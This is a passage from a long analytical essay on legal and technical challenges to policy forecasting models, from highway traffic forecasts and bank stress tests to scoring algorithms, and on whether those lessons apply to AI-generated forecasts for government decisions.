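A court in the same district made a similar ruling in 2015 about the Illiana, a planned tollway between Illinois and Indiana. Environmental Law Reporter's *Openlands v. United States Department of Transportation* (2015) explains that officials had based both the need for the road and the traffic forecast on a "no-build" analysis, but the record did not make clear whether that analysis described a future without the road. The challengers' lawyers at the Environmental Law & Policy Center later reported that the federal highway agency had withdrawn its appeal. But the governor of Illinois had already shelved the project, so the ruling was not the only reason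 the road was never built.

### The Yolo 80 case

The most detailed recent dispute concerns Interstate 80 between Davis and Sacramento in California. The state transport department, Caltrans, planned to add a toll lane in each direction for about $465 million. It had to sign a construction contract by the end of September 2024 or lose an $86 million federal grant.

Caltrans estimated the extra driving with two tools. SACSIM19, the Sacramento region's travel model, predicted that the lanes would increase driving across the region by about 3 percent in 2029, their expected opening year, but reduce it by about 3.5 percent in the long run. The other tool, California's induced travel calculator, applies an elasticity from published research. Caltrans's consultants, Stanek and Milam (2024), used the calculator in *I-80/US 50 Corridor Improvements* to estimate that the chosen design, with 29.6 extra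 lane-miles, would add 154.8 million miles of driving a year.

They then left out trucks, which reduced the figure to 109.9 million. The figure in an earlier draft was 133 million because the analysts had divided annual driving by 300 to get a daily figure, then multiplied by 365 to convert it back.

The final environmental report used the calculator to assess the project's effect on the amount of driving, but used SACSIM19 to estimate greenhouse gases, air pollution and energy use. The report therefore assumed in one chapter that the lanes would increase driving in the long run, and in others that they would reduce it.

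SACSIM19 predicted a reduction because it also predicted that, if Caltrans built nothing, the highway would be so congested by 2049 that many people would take a long detour through the town of Woodland. The new lanes would bring them back to the direct route. In January 2024 the state's air regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), objected that many of those drivers would leave earlier or later instead. CARB (2024) blamed the model's "static" traffic assignment, which puts every peak-hour trip on the roads in that hour, even when the trips exceed the road's capacity. A "dynamic" method can move some trips to quieter times.

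An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 drivers do not fit on the highway at rush hour, and the detour adds 10 miles to each trip. If all of them take the detour, they drive 10,000 extra miles a day. A new lane ends the detours but attracts 6,000 miles of new driving, so total driving falls by 4,000 miles. If 800 of the drivers would have changed their departure time instead, the detours add only 2,000 miles, and the same lane increases total driving by 4,000 miles.

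CARB had several other objections:

- Caltrans assumed the same pattern of homes and jobs with and without the lanes, as officials had in the Illinois tollway case.
- The model failed a standard check against traffic counts at the Sacramento River.
- For designs without the new connecting ramps, Caltrans subtracted 143,600 truck-miles a day from the increase in driving. When it estimated emissions for one such design, it assumed only 25,400.
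- Caltrans did not post the technical appendices online for the full comment period, and some people who asked for them had to wait.

Caltrans had some reasonable answers. Stanek and Milam cite a traffic study in Davis that found longer routes were already faster than the highway at busy times, so the detours were not just a quirk of the model. Caltrans's consultants also warned that a dynamic method might raise the estimate of driving without the project, though they thought it might also lower it. But none of this justifies using the same land-use forecast with and without the project. The consultants themselves wrote that accounting for changes in land use would probably shrink the predicted reduction in driving.

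CARB also quoted Amy Lee's doctoral dissertation, in which an unnamed expert said that Caltrans had rejected model runs showing a long-term increase and "liked" the static one because it supported the project. One anonymous account is weak evidence about Caltrans's motives, but the objections to the model don't depend on them, because an honest modeller could have made the same choices.

The state approved $105 million for the project in May 2024, after dozens of people had urged it to refuse, according to *CTC Lets Flawed Yolo 80 Project Cut the Line*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). Later that month, NRDC and two other environmental groups sued. Their main brief, *Petitioners' Opening Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), argued that the static model and the fixed land use inflated the baseline (the traffic expected without the lanes) and so hid the harm the lanes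 would do.

On 13 August 2025 the court rejected all the challengers' arguments, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Center for Biological Diversity v. California Department of Transportation*. *Judge Blasts, Approves, I-80 Causeway Widening Between Davis and Sacramento*, a critical account from Streetsblog California, which opposes road widening, reports that the judge, Michael Markman, expected no long-term relief from congestion but found that the review complied with state law. Abridged's *Yolo Causeway construction is almost done after 7 years* (2026) reported that Caltrans aimed to open all the lanes that fall.

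The environmental process still had some effect. Because state law made Caltrans estimate the induced driving, the department promised to offset about half of the 109.9 million miles, or a little over a third of the total including trucks, for example by paying for more train and bus service. Susan Handy, who helped develop the calculator, writes in UC Davis Institute of Transportation Studies' *Let's be Honest About Highway Expansions* that better estimates might not change which roads get built, but the public is entitled to know how temporary the congestion relief will be.

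### Should judges defer to the modellers?

Californian courts ask whether an agency followed the required procedure and had "substantial evidence" for its conclusions, not whether it used the best model, so a judge could doubt the project and still approve the review. Caltrans claimed broad discretion over its choice of method. The challengers answered in NRDC's *Petitioners' Reply Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) that the precedent Caltrans cited also requires an agency to support its method with evidence and reasoned argument. They added that Caltrans had told the public that SACSIM19 met current standards, then admitted in court that the model failed one of three tests in the state's guidelines. Caltrans replied that the guidelines were optional and that the model had performed adequately.

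American federal courts are at least as deferential. In 1983 the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. The Court's 2024 Loper Bright decision ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws but left deference on technical facts largely intact. In May 2025, in a case about a railway in Utah, the Court said judges should also give agencies substantial deference on how much detail an environmental review needs. In March 2026 a federal judge upheld the environmental review for widening Interstate 35 through Austin, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Highway Expansion Environmental Review Upheld by Court* (2026).

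The main argument for deference is that judges seldom know enough about modelling to choose between rival experts. Every model also leaves something out, so if any omission were enough to cancel an approval, a determined opponent could block almost any project, including a railway or a wind farm. Deference also protects agencies that use a good model to reject a bad road.

But deference assumes that the agency is using its expertise impartially, and a department that will lose $86 million if it misses a deadline has a reason not to look for faults. Both sides of the Yolo dispute also had expertise. CARB is a state agency with its own specialists, so deferring to Caltrans meant giving less weight to their judgment.

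In the 1970s, American judges disagreed about how closely courts should review agencies' technical decisions. David Bazelon thought that judges without technical training should mostly check whether an agency had disclosed its reasoning and answered its critics, while Harold Leventhal thought they had to learn enough to examine the substance. The Illinois tollway case suggests that the difference can be small in practice. The judge did not have to understand traffic assignment to see that one forecast could not describe the future both with and without the tollway. A court could also see that an agency had used two different figures for the same trucks, or had claimed to meet a standard that its model failed. Deciding whether a static model is acceptable is harder, and the case for deferring to the agency is stronger there.

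Some challenges fail before a court examines the model. In April 2026 a judge in Fresno dismissed a lawsuit by community groups against a Caltrans highway project because they had filed it too late (Fresnoland, 2026). A year earlier, an appeals court had ordered the judge to reconsider the same conclusion. After more than two years of litigation, the court had not ruled on the environmental review.

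### Opening the bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has gone further than most public bodies in opening its models to challenge. Every year it projects how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and uses the results to help set how much capital each bank must hold. For years it published general descriptions of its models but kept important details secret. In December 2024 banking and business groups sued, arguing that the law required the Fed to let the public comment on the models and scenarios.

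In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published detailed documentation of its stress-test models and asked for comments. It also proposed to seek comments on each year's scenarios and on major changes to the models. In February 2026 it settled that year's scenarios and decided to leave banks' existing stress-test capital requirements in place until 2027, so that it could consider the comments before using the models to set new requirements. The process therefore affected banks' requirements before the Federal Reserve had revised the models.

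Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, voted against the proposals and warned that banks would learn to game the tests. Suppose hotel loans and office loans would both lose 8 percent in a recession, but the model predicts only 5 percent for hotels. A bank that discovers this can move $10 billion from offices to hotels and reduce its projected losses by $300 million without becoming any safer. If many banks do the same, they will all hold too many hotel loans.

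Supporters of disclosure can reply that outsiders could find and report the error in the hotel estimate, but a bank that benefits from an error has little reason to mention it. Bank staff are therefore likely to find faults that make requirements too high more often than faults that make them too low. Taxpayers, who may have to pay if a bank fails, rarely employ anyone to read model documentation. The Federal Reserve could partly correct for this by paying independent reviewers to look for errors that favour the banks.

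### People scored by a formula

Systems that make decisions about individuals face a different kind of challenge. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* defines contestability as a person's right to know why the government is making a decision and to have a chance to challenge it. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process often requires both. Lawfare lists unclear letters, trade secrets and a lack of resources as common obstacles.

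The Houston school district used a private company's formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test results and could dismiss those with low scores. The teachers' union sued. The company kept the formula as a trade secret, so teachers could not check their own scores. The district also would not correct individual errors promptly, because changing one teacher's score could change everyone else's. In 2017 a federal judge rejected some of the union's claims but allowed the due process claim to go to trial. The district then settled, agreeing not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

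Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to explain the formula, calling it a trade secret. A lawsuit, K.W. v. Armstrong, forced the state to disclose it. Experts found that officials had discarded most of the historical records before building the formula because the data were incomplete or plainly wrong. In 2016 the court ruled that the system violated due process, and the state later agreed to develop a new one. People who appealed individually might have recovered some of their money, but getting the formula replaced took a class action on behalf of about 4,000 people.

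European law gives individuals a more explicit right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company that scored her must explain in understandable terms how it used her data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a sensitivity analysis for one person. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator can see the information and decide how much to release.

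A right of appeal doesn't help people who don't use it. Families of elderly patients are suing UnitedHealth, an American insurer. They say it relied on an AI system's forecasts of how long patients would need care after leaving hospital, and stopped paying for that care too soon. The company denies that the system makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract to continue.

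The families allege that more than 90 percent of the denials patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed. If both figures are right, the appeals are weak evidence of how often the forecasts were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But the figures suggest that a company could keep using a faulty system for years while correcting only a few of its mistakes.

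### Does a challenge need an identifiable victim?

These cases suggest that challenging a model works best when a decision harms an identifiable person, and worst when a forecast's harm is spread over a population. This makes economic sense. If a bad traffic forecast wastes $200 million in a region of two million people, each loses $100, which wouldn't pay for an hour of a lawyer's time. A disabled person in Idaho who loses $10,000 of care a year has a much stronger reason to fight the decision.

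England's 2020 exam grades seem at first to fit the claim well. After the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to award grades. Teachers ranked their pupils, and in larger classes the algorithm assigned grades mainly according to how the school's earlier pupils had done. A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade was therefore unlikely to get it. On 13 August, students learned that the algorithm had lowered nearly 40 percent of the A-level grades their teachers had proposed. They protested in the streets and threatened to sue, and four days later the government let them use their teachers' grades instead.

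Yet Ofqual had kept its basic approach after a public consultation that spring drew more than 12,000 responses. At that stage, no student knew that they would lose out. Ofqual had also tested the algorithm on the previous year's results, but it had no teachers' rankings for that year, so it ranked pupils by their actual exam marks. This was a form of leakage, which few people outside the regulator noticed before results day.

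The reversal also caused problems. The share of A-level grades that were A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to about 38 percent. That left some universities with more students than they had planned for and made grades harder to compare across years. The people affected were scattered and mostly silent. Using teachers' grades was probably still better than keeping the algorithm, but the protests put little pressure on the government to look for a third option.

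Other cases contradict the claim. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine tax, benefit and housing records and flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil-rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued without having to show that the system had wrongly flagged anyone. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the government had disclosed too little for anyone to check how the system worked. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. The Illinois tollway challengers also won their dispute over a forecast for a whole region. Judging by the UnitedHealth figures, even people with a large personal loss often don't contest it.

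An identifiable victim therefore helps challengers but is neither necessary nor sufficient for winning. Success seems to depend at least as much on whether challengers can see how the system works and point to a breach of a clear rule. The Houston teachers could show that nobody let them check their scores. The Yolo challengers had plenty of information, but the law left the choice of model largely to Caltrans. This conclusion is tentative, because a dozen prominent cases are not a fair sample of all challenges, and most unsuccessful appeals never make the news.

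The individual rights won in these cases would do little to help residents challenge an AI traffic forecast, so they would have to rely on environmental law, as in the Yolo case. Much of the best evidence in that case came from Caltrans's own consultants, who had written down the model's limitations. A language model might produce a forecast without any such record. An agency that uses one could publish its prompts, the results and an independent modeller's comments. It could also run a reasonable number of alternative cases that residents request during the comment period.

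Legislators could also write the principle of the Illinois ruling into law by requiring an agency to use separate forecasts of homes and jobs with and without the project, or to explain why the two forecasts would be the same. A judge could enforce that requirement without knowing how the AI system works.

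## The argument that the lessons carry over to AI

The case for holding AI forecasts to the lessons of roads, climate and epidemics rests on four premises:

1. Officials put AI forecasts to the same uses as policy models.
2. The old failures had causes that AI systems share.
3. Practices such as filing forecasts in advance, independent review and public challenge reduced those failures.
4. Officials can apply the same practices to AI systems.

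If all four hold, a ministry that buys an AI forecast already knows much of what to ask for, but there is a serious objection to each of them.

### Predicting outcomes and predicting effects

Officials mostly use policy models to compare options, so the first premise is doubtful if AI systems can only predict what will happen if policy stays the same. Much AI work on traffic does only that. *Generalising Travel Time Prediction To Varying Route Choices In Urban Networks* (2026) observes that most such systems use past traffic patterns to predict how those patterns will continue. Other neural networks imitate the route-assignment step of a travel model, but they are usually trained on one fixed set of roads. Researchers have paid less attention to what happens when the roads change, according to *Metalearning traffic assignment for network disruptions with graph convolutional neural networks*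 (2026).

An official can at least ask a language model about the effect of a change. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tested such answers in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, using two field experiments that promoted COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants whose results the researchers held back. Four language models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

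The researchers also trained the models on a fifth of the trial's own participants. The models then predicted vaccination rates about right, but their predicted effect of the payment, 1.6 to 2.8 points, followed the 1.6-point effect in that small sample. Across the five Swedish treatments, these models did no better than a forecast of no effect.

Those four were fairly small open-weight models, and newer models have done better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized experiments, and asked how large each effect would be. The results came out after the models' training cutoffs. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Always predicting zero would have given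 an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers would have given 0.035.

It is therefore reasonable to ask the best current models about effects. But governments don't assign roads at random, and a road's effect builds up over decades, so a model that predicts the results of experiments well may not predict the effects of roads well. The premise that governments act on language models' forecasts is also partly a prediction, since few have said that they did so.

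### Causes that AI shares

Many of the old failures had more to do with financial incentives than with the models' equations, because promoters needed high forecasts. A ministry that wants a road still writes the question, supplies the growth assumptions and decides which answer to publish, even when the forecast comes from an AI system that gains nothing from the road.

Language models may also have picked up mistakes from human writing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models that are now old on 568 yes-or-no questions. On average, all three overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. Their errors varied by topic in much the same way as those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed. The comparison covers only five topics, so it is weak evidence that the models learned the bias from people.

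AI systems also share technical causes of failure with transport models. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) mentions an algorithm that learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. Doctors had tended to put those patients in intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a hospital had used the prediction to give asthma patients less care, it would have removed the treatment that made the prediction correct. A system trained on records of widened roads can make the same kind of mistake, because planners chose which roads to widen.

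The second premise is therefore mostly right. AI systems also have faults that travel models lack, such as sensitivity to the wording of a question, so the old practices will be useful but not sufficient.

### Whether the old practices worked

Some of the practices clearly find errors. For example, economists discovered the false Uzbek figures in the climate damage study by leaving out one country at a time. It is harder to show that the practices improved forecasts or decisions. Federal review probably explains only part of the improvement in American public transport forecasts, and California widened Interstate 80 despite detailed objections to the model.

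Even combining models, one of the better-tested practices, can improve accuracy only slightly. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) point out in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* that the CDC's ensemble of COVID-19 death forecasts was only 1 percent more accurate than the best single model. They attribute the small gain to models making similar mistakes because they use similar methods and the same data. In a group of models that forecast COVID-19 cases, the average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.6.

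Correlation limits what an ensemble can achieve. Suppose N models are unbiased and equally accurate, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ. The typical (root-mean-square) error of their average, as a share of one model's error, is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If 28 models have independent errors, the typical error of their average is 0.19 times that of a single model, so averaging removes about four-fifths of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the ratio is 0.78, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.77.

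Comparing the ensemble with the best model is a little unfair, because nobody knew in advance which model would be best. The best model's absolute error was 67 percent of a naive baseline's, the ensemble's was 66 percent and the median model's was 87 percent. Combining the models worked, but mainly by protecting against a bad choice of model. A health agency that picked a middling one would have had an error about a third larger than the ensemble's.

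### AI models that err together

Asking several AI models may not give a ministry the same protection, because the models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. More accurate models were more alike in their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

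A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting provided no way to tell which answer that was.

The forecast errors of Spiro's three models had an average correlation of 0.77, but part of that correlation comes from how error is measured. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two people who independently answer 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

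Choosing a second model from a different company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both do so is

pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, typical of models from the same family in one test, both accept 9.8 percent of the false claims. With a correlation of 0.26, typical of models from different families, both accept 8.2 percent. Halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces the figure to 4.2 percent. A ministry that needs a checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it. In the actual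 measurements, mixing families lowered the rate from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method and raised it slightly with another.

Combining AI forecasts can still improve accuracy if the models are different enough. On 113 tournament questions, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that the best combination of five forecasts drew on four models. Dropping Grok 4, whose forecasts differed from the others more than most, lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers, who work at a forecasting company, picked the best of 101 combinations using the same questions they scored it on, so the benefit is probably exaggerated.

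Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, set the weights for 15 models on older questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after every model's training cutoff. The weighted combination beat each individual model. So a ministry can reasonably combine models if it has past questions on which to weight them, but it shouldn't treat agreement among five models as five independent pieces of evidence.

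### A record that belongs to an old model

A track record is only useful if it describes the system in use, but suppliers replace AI models within months. The newest model usually has the fewest results to test it on. Vivalt could test some older models on 36 papers, but GPT-6 Astra on only the 21 that had appeared since its cutoff. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026), which tested forecasts of drug trials, found no usable results after the cutoff of Claude Sonnet 5 and only five comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers had to use the much older Llama 3.1 to check whether a model could forecast results it had not seen.

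Replacing a model may change less than this suggests. On the same 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra and four earlier models (Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Opus) all had mean squared errors between 0.021 and 0.024. Only the older GPT-5.1 was clearly worse, at 0.030. A ministry that switched between any of the first five would have kept roughly the same accuracy.

The ministry could therefore keep one record for its whole procedure, including the prompts, the sources and the way it combines answers, instead of starting a new record for each model. That record would still be weak evidence about a rare question on which a new model behaves differently.

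### No equation to attack

California's air regulator could object to the "static" traffic assignment in the model for Interstate 80 because the model had a written rule for assigning trips to roads. A language model has billions of numerical weights, and a critic can't point to one that determines when drivers leave home. In The Regulatory Review, Jacobs and Mulligan acknowledge that even experts can't fully understand complex AI systems by reviewing their code. A critic can dispute an explanation the model writes, but the forecast may not have depended on the reasons in that explanation. Disclosure rules may not solve this. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) cites research suggesting that legal duties and technical transparency together may still not enable people to contest a decision.

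Some older models were also hard to criticize. CovidSim had 940 inputs, and outsiders still can't run PRIMES. Critics of a closed model can instead test how its output responds to changes in the question, which is easier with AI systems. *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* (2026) describes a network that learned to imitate a traffic simulator for the Nashville area. The network produces a forecast in about 53 milliseconds, so 10,000 forecasts would take about nine minutes, whereas the simulator needs a full run for each scenario. Language models are slower, but one commercial forecast cost eight dollars in mid-2026. At that price, a thousand reruns would cost $8,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a road.

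If a model is easy to rerun, a critic can change the intervention in its input and see whether the prediction changes. In the study of drug trials, the researchers replaced the drug in each trial's description with an unrelated one, such as the hay fever drug loratadine in trials for heart and metabolic disease. The language model's predicted effects shrank, which suggests that it was using information about the drug, although on one measure they shrank less than the researchers had required in advance. A critic of a road forecast could likewise replace the new road with new road signs. If the model still predicted that journeys would be six minutes shorter, the prediction would have little to do with the road.

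Reruns don't show whether a forecast is right. If every answer is four minutes too optimistic, the average of a thousand answers will be too. The Nashville network also learned from the simulator, so it will tend to repeat the simulator's errors.

Another option is to build a neural network whose parts people can interpret. *Interpretable long-term traffic modelling on national road networks using theory-informed deep learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one based on the four-step travel model. Readers can see, for example, how quickly predicted travel between two places falls as the journey gets longer. The network explained 72 percent of the variation in traffic across 5,088 stretches of major road, and 67 percent in areas not used in training. Because the paper states that travel times come from road lengths and speed limits, a critic can quickly see that the model leaves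 out delays from congestion and so can't estimate how much time a less crowded road would save.

The fourth premise holds for tests of how an AI system behaves and for systems with readable parts. It is weakest where a challenge depends on finding the assumption behind a particular number.

### Forecasts that should not decide

Even if all four premises are true, some forecasts might be a bad basis for decisions, however well they pass their tests. Wang and colleagues argue this about "predictive optimization", in which an institution uses machine-learning predictions about a person's future to make decisions about that person. They examined eight examples, including the COMPAS risk score and a tool that predicts which students will drop out. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight, and concluded that such systems should count as illegitimate until their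 developers show otherwise.

Better validation would fix some of the flaws. A company sold hospitals a system for predicting sepsis and said it would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't between 76 and 83 percent of the time. A later study found that it did so 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An independent test before the sale could have revealed the shortfall.

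Other flaws would remain even if the predictions were excellent. Tutoring won't help a student who is likely to drop out because the family is moving to another city. Officials once considered using a formula to predict which patients would live longest after a kidney transplant, and giving donated kidneys to them. Wang and colleagues say this would have given people with kidney disease less reason to look after themselves, because someone whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant.

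Supporters of prediction reply that the alternative is unaided human judgement, which also errs. Wang and colleagues agree that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. Vivalt similarly argues that when policymakers have no experiment to rely on, an AI forecast only has to improve on the human one. This is a good reply when someone has to decide at once and has no other method.

Institutions can often use another method, such as a written rule or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. In one study that Wang and colleagues cite, people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 inputs. A simple formula with two inputs also did about as well. If a short public formula performs as well as a secret score, it is hard to justify using the secret score, because defendants have more difficulty challenging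 its results.

Wang and colleagues limit their argument to decisions about individuals and list traffic prediction among the systems it does not cover. That exclusion seems right, because a region can debate and reject a road, while a single defendant can't reject a risk score. But their distinction between predicting an outcome and knowing what to do about it applies equally to roads. And since a ministry already has travel models and published elasticities, an AI forecast of a road's effect has to beat both of those, not just an official's intuition.

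### A ministry asks about a new road

Suppose that in 2027 a ministry asks an AI system whether a new road between two towns would cut journey times. The road would open in 2031. The system forecasts that in the morning peak in 2036, the trip would take 30 minutes without the road and 24 minutes with it.

| When | What the ministry should file | Can anyone supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The exact question, the smallest saving that would justify the cost and the largest acceptable error | Yes |
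| | The model version, the prompts, the sources and every answer | Yes, if the supplier cooperates |
| | Forecasts with and without the road, each with a range and its own forecast of homes and jobs | Yes |
| | A travel model's forecast, the elasticity implied by the AI forecasts and the result of the road-signs test | Yes |
| | No-road forecasts for ten similar routes where nobody plans to build | Yes |
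| | An outside reviewer's report, with answers to residents' objections | Yes |
| | The system's record on nine-year forecasts of what roads do | Not yet |
| | An account of how the system reached its numbers that a critic can check | Not yet |
| At opening | Traffic counts and journey times on the new road and the roads around it | Yes |
| | A rerun of the 2027 model with the actual population and fuel prices | Only if someone kept the model |
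| | An estimate of what current traffic would be without the road | Yes, roughly |
| Five years later | New counts and journey times, and a list of what developers have built nearby | Yes |
| | Journey times on the ten comparison routes | Yes |
| | The journey time without the road in 2036 | Never, except as an estimate |

The rerun at opening helps to show where the error came from. If the old model gets the traffic right once it has the correct population, the inputs were at fault. If the forecast is still wrong, the problem is the model or something the ministry didn't think to include.

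To estimate what traffic would have been without the road, the ministry could copy a method that Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes*, applied to New York's congestion charge. The charge affected travel across the city, so no untouched area could serve as a comparison. Instead, they tested an AI model on a period before the charge began, then used it to extend earlier travel patterns past the start of the charge. They estimated that bus ridership was 6.4 percent higher than it would have been without the charge, while the transport authority had reported 12 percent growth. The method is less suitable for 2036, because by then many other things will have changed since the road opened.

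The comparison routes are more useful by that point. Suppose the trip takes 28 minutes in 2036. The road appears to save two minutes compared with the original no-road forecast of 30. But suppose trips on the ten comparison routes are also 5 percent quicker than the system forecast. If its no-road forecast for this route was too slow by the same proportion, the trip would have taken 28.5 minutes without the road, and the saving is only half a minute instead of the promised six. The correction is rough because ministries tend to plan roads where they expect the most traffic, and it is possible only if the ministry filed forecasts for those ten routes in 2027.

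A travel model would leave some of the same gaps, including the 2036 journey time without the road. A long-range record for AI systems will exist only if ministries start filing forecasts now, and by then it will cover models that nobody uses any more. The lack of an account of the AI system's reasoning is a bigger disadvantage. If the travel model predicts a saving of two minutes and the AI system predicts six, planners can find out which assumptions produce the two-minute figure. Until someone can do the same for the six-minute figure, the ministry would need separate evidence for the extra four minutes, such as the measured effects of roads it has already built.
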